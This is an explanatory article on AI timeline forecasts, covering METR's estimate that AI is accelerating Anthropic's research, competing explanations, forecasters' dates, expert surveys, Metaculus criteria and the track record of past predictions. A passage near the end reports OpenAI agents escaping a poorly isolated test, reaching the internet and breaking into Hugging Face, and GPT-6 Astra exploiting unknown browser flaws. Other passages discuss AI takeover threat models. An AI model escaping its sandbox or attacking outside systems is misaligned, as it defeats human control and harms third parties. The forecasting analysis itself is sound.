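Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and counts of lines of code. METR also interviewed about 15 employees on an agreed range of topics. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

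METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

Unreleased models account for part of this result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and including the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi. People outside the company could not see this part of the trend.

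In looking for the cause, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

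The evidence on AI's share is less reliable than the benchmark scores. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because previous research had shown that people estimate such effects poorly.

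If the employees are right, a twelvefold gain in their productivity has made progress only 1.7 times as fast. If the same relationship held, another twelvefold gain would bring the pace to about 2.9 times the original, which is fast but not explosive. Some of the benefit may be still to come, because work done with October's tools improves models released later. Employees may also be exaggerating their productivity gain, in which case a real gain of a given size speeds up progress more than calculated here.

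Most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. So Anthropic had recursive self-improvement in the sense that AI was helping to build better AI, but people were still central to the work.

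METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether in ideas for better algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, or data. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current understanding. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

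METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the published version "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones. Other critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs the company's cooperation for access.

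METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Other explanations for the faster progress

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report that METR gave reasons why its estimate could be too high. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look fast by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and because AECI has sometimes understated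 the growth in real-world effects.

The slow start seems to affect the estimate. A company that begins behind its competitors and catches up will have a steep curve for a while even if the leading edge of the field moves at a constant speed. Lorica reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, and that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

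nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments on the forum LessWrong, offers a more specific version of this explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. The two companies may therefore have had the same one-time boost, from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. Nobody attributed OpenAI's boost to coding agents, which in 2024 weren't good enough to cause it.

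This is a serious rival explanation because it accounts for both the size and the suddenness of the change. It fits less well with METR's view that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025, but METR could publish only part of its evidence for that.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from a bigger model is real progress, but a forecaster shouldn't expect one every few months. thezvi thinks that the internal models rule out a jump with *no* later acceleration, and METR reached the same conclusion. They don't rule out a mixture of the two.

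According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This needn't contradict METR, which confidently ruled out only training compute as the cause. The economists' analysis doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI.

### How forecasters reacted

Lifland and colleagues published their update five days after METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. They calculated that the real world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

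| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

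Most of the methods give 2027, but they aren't independent, because several use Anthropic's figures. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, more than one date in the table will be too early.

The last row deserves the most suspicion. The forecasters ran their model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs that matched METR's result. Since the model gave that result a probability below 4%, the remaining runs have unusually aggressive assumptions. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with AI's inability to make the most important contributions alone. The mismatch between the model and METR's result may mean that the model's assumptions should be more aggressive, or that it has a flaw that selecting runs can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and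 reached no strong conclusion.

They also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, which gave later dates. A simple extrapolation shows how sensitive the forecast is to the May figure. If the extra speed grew from 0.2 times the historical rate in May to 0.7 in November, and kept multiplying by the same factor every six months, progress would be nearly 10 times as fast as the historical rate by November 2027. If the May speed-up was really 1.4 times, the same method gives about 3 times. METR's uncertainty is wide enough to allow either May figure.

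Their final forecast, which also reflects their own judgment, is that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. This implies they expect TED-AI within months of a SAR.

The forecast for a SAR assumes that companies and governments don't deliberately slow AI development by much, so an overall probability has to account for the chance that they do. For example, someone who gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a one-in-three chance, would put the overall probability at 43%. Lifland and colleagues are calling for such a slowdown.

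Other forecasters reacted to the same report, but they were not all dating the same event.

| Forecaster | Event | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; he would be surprised if nothing close to it arrived by the end of 2028 without a slowdown |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence | Expects it by 2030 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher and OpenAI board member | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

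Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people now expected full superintelligence in 2027. He revised his own forecast only slightly. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had already described this kind of acceleration, and that readers who needed METR to confirm it should have changed their minds months earlier. About six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

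METR's team had not expected progress to accelerate substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the automation of AI research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

Christiano's view is the most alarming of the three, and it concerns more than capability. To take over within a year, AI would have to become capable enough, attempt it, either unprompted or on instruction, and defeat whatever people did to stop it. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mother Jones also quotes him on the risk of a disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months, but describes that fear as an outlier. Most people who worry about such outcomes still expect them to be a few years away.

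Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that acceleration will keep causing more acceleration. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the Anthropic study or see the unredacted version.

These forecasts aren't independent of one another, because they rest largely on one study of one company, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it.

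### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Naam, argued in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to sustain itself. METR's report, published two months later, answers only part of this argument.

If METR is right about the cause, AI was already helping research a great deal. But a speed-up can be large even when the feedback is weak. Similarly, a factory that buys a machine that doubles its output can spend the extra profit on more machines, but its growth depends on whether each purchase pays for a bigger one next time. METR measured roughly how much AI had raised Anthropic's pace by October, which does not establish which row of the table on software doublings Anthropic is in.

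Limits on computing power are the main reason to expect weak feedback. METR did not find a significant bottleneck, which is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, in which Anthropic would already have run short of chips for experiments. But METR considers the finding tentative, and it covers only one company over 12 months. Even a forecast of a SAR in late 2027 and superintelligence in 2028 extends beyond that period.

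In his November analysis of real work, Naam estimated that AI could complete 16-minute research tasks inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate. Extrapolations from METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index give tasks 33 times as long at the same success rate, and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too optimistic by a factor of more than 100.

At four months per doubling, a constant 33-fold gap delays a milestone by only about 20 months, or five doublings. Insiders work ten times faster than the newcomers whom METR times, and allowing for this reduces the gap to a factor of 3.3 and the delay to about seven months.

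Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than in the extrapolations. An insider who works ten times as fast as a newcomer would need 200 hours for a task that METR rates at 2,000 hours. Going from 16 minutes to 200 hours takes between nine and ten doublings, which would take just over three years at four months per doubling, or more than six years at eight.

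Five months is a short period for estimating a trend, and changes in what researchers delegate may have affected this trend too. Naam's data still bear more directly on the forecasts than benchmark results do, because they come from people trying to improve AI.

METR's study doesn't answer this objection, because its 1.9 is a rate of progress on well-specified tasks. Defenders of the short forecasts can reply that much of AI research is well specified. An agent that makes training 10% cheaper has produced a result that a computer can verify, and it might keep finding such savings while remaining poor at planning a research programme. It is unclear whether enough of the research is like this to keep the feedback going, and Anthropic's redactions probably cover some of the best evidence.

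Anthropic's scores in 2027 should help distinguish the explanations. dprkay estimates the company's recent progress at about 29 AECI points a year. If that rate continues, nostalgebraist's one-time boost will look like the better explanation for 2026. If the index rises by 50 points, AI is probably accelerating its own development. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic's chief executive has called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and a low score might mean only that Anthropic had done so.

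## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and public predictions

The short forecasts of November 2026 came from a small group of people reading much the same data. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect the judgments of hundreds or thousands of others, and company leaders and their critics make their own predictions. The dates range from "already" to the end of the century, partly because people are answering different questions.

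### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Each participant received a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short.

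One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what machines could do, regardless of whether anyone would use them, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

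The forecast dates for machines that could do every task and machines that could do every occupation have been more than fifty years apart in every survey. The dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
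|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The occupation date for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose respondents put full automation 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents had to date it for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a robot performing surgery, for example, may well have made them more cautious. They may also not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have dated the adoption of AI despite instructions not to.

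The dates also depended on whether the question asked for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents gave the years by which the chance of a milestone being reached would be 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance of it being reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% point at 2040, 17 years away, and the second put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight.

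Turning thousands of answers into one date also takes some judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of arrival by 2047 at 80%, 65% and 5%. The average is 50%, so 2047 is the combined date for a 50% chance of arrival. The median is 65%, so an analyst who used medians would report an earlier year.

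The answers also suggest that researchers don't derive their date for high-level machine intelligence from their views on particular tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, that date moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 individual tasks moved an average of only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later.

The exact definition also seems to have little effect on the researchers' answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey with a much easier milestone, in which machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined date was 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which required machines to do every task. The 2042 date is therefore probably best read as researchers' date for "human-level AI" in a loose sense.

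### Who takes part

AI Impacts published its most recent survey results in September 2026 but collected the responses in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey predates GPT-5 and every mathematical result of 2026, so the same researchers might well give an earlier date today. Their estimate had already dropped from 45 years away to 18 over eight years.

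About 10% of those invited replied, so those who replied may have unusual views. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that any such bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. She did find that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply. Those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a more balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

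Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also missing from the AI Impacts sample, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences from which it is drawn. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at these companies. Including more company researchers would therefore probably make the forecast date earlier. It is unclear whether the date would be more accurate, since company researchers know more about the newest models but also have more reason to believe in them.

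This problem was worse in earlier surveys. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 people who answered a well-known survey by Müller and Bostrom had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that only 29 were among the most cited AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI are likely to think it is achievable.

Grace herself sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable. She defends the surveys mainly by arguing that governments have to act on some view of the future anyway, and that many informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

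### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports FRI's April and May 2026 survey, which asked them about AGI. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

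This definition is demanding. A system that outperformed top lawyers, accountants and engineers but was mediocre at air traffic control would not meet it, and neither would one that did a $100 piece of legal work for $600.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would be recognized before 2100 and, *if* so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional date of 2047. News reports tend to drop the "if", which makes AGI by those dates sound more likely than the forecasts imply. The experts' figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065, because experts put three quarters of the conditional probability before that year. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate, since the median answers to two questions needn't describe any one person's view.

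The panel was forecasting when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would arrive. If a qualifying system appeared in 2040 and the panel took four years to be convinced, the correct answer would be 2044.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) once misreported a question of this type. It had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the panel's results, reports this as a 23% *chance* of the scenario. These differ because an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. FRI corrected its report after a critic, titotal, pointed out the problem, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

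A looser definition of AGI gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The median respondent therefore expected AGI around 2030, about 20 years before the FRI panel's date.

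More than half of the Cybernews respondents, 52.4%, also thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said that it existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% must have given both answers. They may have expected a breakthrough soon, or may not have considered the two questions together. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 5.9% said superintelligence already existed, while 69.6% thought it needed a breakthrough. The survey is too small to support many conclusions about researchers in general, but it shows that a claim that experts expect AGI by a certain date means little without a definition of AGI.

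### What Metaculus's questions require

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, anybody can submit a probability distribution for an event and revise it at any time, and the site combines the submissions. Its two best-known questions about AI each have detailed criteria that a single system has to meet, so a developer can't bundle separate programs to meet them.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
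|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes for human in a typed chat, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes for human in a two-hour test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, and the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam | At least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average |
| Other skills | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model car from instructions, and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
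| Median in late July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

A Winograd schema tests common sense with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the system has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy.

Many of these items were easy for the models of 2026, so the dates depend on the few that were harder or untested. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the chat is the hardest requirement for weakly general AI because it is the only one with an opponent. A person who bet against "weak AGI" on the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the requirements for a unified system and for playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game. Developers have little commercial reason to train their best model on the game, so the date depends partly on whether anyone tries.

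The model car matters most for the second question. A system with exceptional intellectual abilities would not count as general AI if it couldn't control a robot well enough to assemble the car, so the October 2032 date is partly a forecast about robotics. The FRI panel's definition excludes physical work, but the panel's date is much later. This is probably because its definition requires AI to outperform excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the Metaculus question requires only a few specific tests.

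A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a vote by the question's author and two experts could settle the question on general AI. Developers may have their own reasons to make such a statement, but it must be about these criteria, so OpenAI's welcome to the "AGI era" in September 2026 was not enough.

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a Metaculus question, asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, including physical tasks such as professional sport. The median was 42 months in November 2024 and 33 months in October 2025, from 332 forecasters. In July 2025, the forecast gave a 25% probability to less than eight months and 25% to more than ten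 years, including 12% to more than fifty years.

Adding 33 months to August 2028 gives superintelligence in May 2031, more than a year before the median for general AI. That order is impossible, because a system that matched the best human at every task could also assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires. The mismatch arises partly because different people answered the two questions, more than five times as many for general AI as for the interval. Also, when two waiting times each have a long tail of late dates, the median of the total is usually later than the sum of the two medians. Getting a date for superintelligence from Metaculus therefore requires a question about that date.

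### The reasons behind public predictions

Company leaders and their critics seldom give a probability distribution or exact criteria with their predictions, so outsiders have to judge those predictions mostly by the reasons offered. Some kinds of reason are better evidence for a date than others.

| Reason | What it is good evidence for | Weakness as evidence for a date |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | What the next models can do | Outsiders can't check it, and it covers months, not decades |
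| A striking result | That AI can do one particular thing | Other abilities may lag far behind |
| A trend | The recent rate of progress | The rate can change, and the end point may be unclear |
| A company plan | What the company will spend money on | Research doesn't have to succeed on schedule |
| An analogy | How events might unfold | It contains no measurement |

In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote in an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", though it could take longer. He based this on how predictably AI models had improved as developers gave them more computing power and data. Two thousand days from the essay is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038. Both spans arguably count as "a few thousand days", so the prediction can hardly fail before the late 2030s.

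On 19 February 2026, at a summit in India, he said OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. That points to early 2028, about 1,240 days after his essay. He had either shortened his forecast considerably or switched to an easier milestone, since "early versions" could be much less capable than full superintelligence.

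Speaking to journalists afterwards, Altman supported the claim with First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. "The model got seven out of 10," he said. OpenAI's account, *Our First Proof submissions*, was more cautious. OpenAI considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, with others still under review, and had withdrawn its claim about one more.

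Even seven correct proofs would be evidence only about mathematics. First Proof was good evidence about that, because the Erdős result followed in May and the Riemann hypothesis in November. But OpenAI's agents were still failing at most research tasks of four to eight hours in October, so it would have been too optimistic to infer from First Proof that AI would soon be equally good at running a laboratory or a law firm.

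In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main evidence is the trend in METR's time horizon, and he makes the forecast more useful by listing what would make it wrong. AI research might accelerate itself, which would bring the date forward. A shortage of computing power around 2028, or models' inability to learn on the job, might delay it. He also forecasts use separately from ability, giving an even chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of these jobs to actually doing half of them.

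### Claims that the singularity has begun

In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk and then Altman said that the *singularity* had arrived. The term usually means the point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technological progress. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk pointed to AI systems hacking outside organizations and solving open mathematical problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

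Musk's striking examples show that AI could do things its developers had not expected, but not that people had lost control of progress in general. OpenAI was able to pause some of its training for two weeks in August. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that people could still shut the systems off if they wanted to.

Marcus's other main objection was that none of the executives had defined what they meant. That objection is hard to answer, because a claim about the singularity needs a test at least as much as a claim about AGI does. His evidence from employers is weaker. He cited companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people, which shows that some managers overestimated the products they bought, but doesn't show what the best unreleased models can do.

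Marcus also predicted that no singularity would occur in this decade, and the quoted passage gives no method for arriving at that date. But he has made at least one prediction that could clearly be proved wrong. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks for a bet, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Marcus wins if AI can't do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

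Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's incompetence in failing to isolate its test properly. He said the attack was tedious automation that revealed nothing about superintelligence. He is probably right that proper isolation would have stopped it. But bad isolation explains only how the agents reached the internet, not how they then broke into another company. His argument also applies only to the July attack. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had used previously unknown flaws in a browser component, which is harder to dismiss.

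Crowcroft added that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. This is a useful reminder that using AI in AI research doesn't automatically cause an intelligence explosion. But the analogy doesn't show how strong the feedback is now, and an automated researcher could affect the pace of research very differently from a compiler.

At the India summit, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Hassabis both questioned whether current architectures can lead to AGI. LeCun has long argued that models trained mainly on text lack an adequate understanding of the physical world. If he is right, extrapolating the trend in language models will never give the right date. However, developers keep changing the design. Even if language models alone cannot lead to AGI, it could still arrive in 2030 if somebody added the missing part in 2029.

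The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to a black hole. Someone falling in crosses the point of no return without noticing, and people might pass the singularity in the same way. This is a good reason not to be too confident that it hasn't begun, but if nothing looks different at the crossing, nothing observed today can be evidence that it has. Bostrom also said, more specifically, that working with current AI is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day at work. He was describing an inability to learn from experience, which researchers can test for.

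Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, warned that every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point. If a quantity doubles each year, the latest year's growth always exceeds all the growth before it. The feeling that everything is suddenly happening at once is therefore poor evidence of a turning point. A change in the doubling time would be better evidence, because the doubling time stays constant in steady exponential growth. METR was looking for such a change at Anthropic.

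### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*. The argument that followed was partly about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation in which a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of the environments, but the best AI model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March.

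The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives two scores for Astra. A model needs a *harness* to play the games. This is the software that shows it each state of the game, passes on its moves and keeps a record of earlier ones. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the information in front of it.

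OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in The Next Web, objected that only the lower score allows a fair comparison with other companies' models. Someone choosing between two models should compare standard scores, but a customer will use Astra with OpenAI's software and cares more about how well the combination works. The disagreement resembles the one over memory, where Hendrycks and colleagues refuse to credit a model for software that works around its weaknesses.

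The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and neither score would have led it to do so. It treats its benchmarks as tests that an AGI should pass, but a system could pass them and still lack other abilities. François Chollet, who created the first version, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, a perfect score on one benchmark mainly means that researchers need to look for new tasks. If they search for a year and find none, that will be much stronger evidence of AGI than a score of 99.9%.

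On 24 July, the best result was Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which Live Science cited that summer to show how far AI still was from people. Astra's lower score doubled that result within six weeks.

### How earlier predictions turned out

The best-known study of past predictions is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They analysed 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level, dating back to the mid-twentieth century. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed.

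Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that their data had no column for whether somebody was an expert, and that they had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. In Grace's own analysis the groups did differ, and AGI researchers expected human-level AI substantially sooner than other AI researchers did.

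Her correction doesn't affect the finding about 15 to 25 years. The AI Impacts survey of 2024 gave a date 18 years away, which falls within that range. But researchers put AI 45 years away in 2016, so they haven't always predicted it the same number of years away.

Many predictions have been too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In April 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI has also been too early, as this history shows.

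| When people made the forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 |
| October 2022 | 2028 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 |

The first and third rows come from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). January 2026 passed without a system that met the criteria, and in July 2026 the median forecast was still about two years away. A missed median doesn't make a forecast bad, because half the probability was on later dates. But the median moved 25 years earlier and then two and a half years later, which suggests that forecasters overreacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4 after badly underestimating, in 2020, how fast AI would progress.

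Sceptics have also been wrong. In January 2022 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that no language model would learn from text that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. If a proof that Claude found with a mathematician's guidance counts, the second estimate was 24 years too late.

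These cases can't be used to estimate how often forecasters are wrong, because people remember the most spectacular mistakes. Among them, the predictions that came too early were about AI doing everything or passing a whole list of tests, while those that came too late were about a single ability. One possible reason is that a forecaster who sees rapid progress in one field can easily overlook the slowest item on a list, and one who focuses on the slowest item can underestimate the fastest.

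Forecasts can be scored more fairly when panels record probabilities. In 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter of FRI's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The least optimistic quarter gave 30%. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, the optimists score 0.04 and the pessimists 0.49. The result on one question could be luck, and scores become informative only over dozens of questions.

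FRI's experts also seem to have been too cautious about METR's benchmark. When the survey began in April 2026, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability was one and a half hours long. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Their median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from one and a half hours to eight requires 2.4 doublings, which would be finished by September 2027 even at METR's old pace of seven months each. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 implies a doubling time of about 20 months, so the experts either expected a sharp slowdown or didn't do this calculation.
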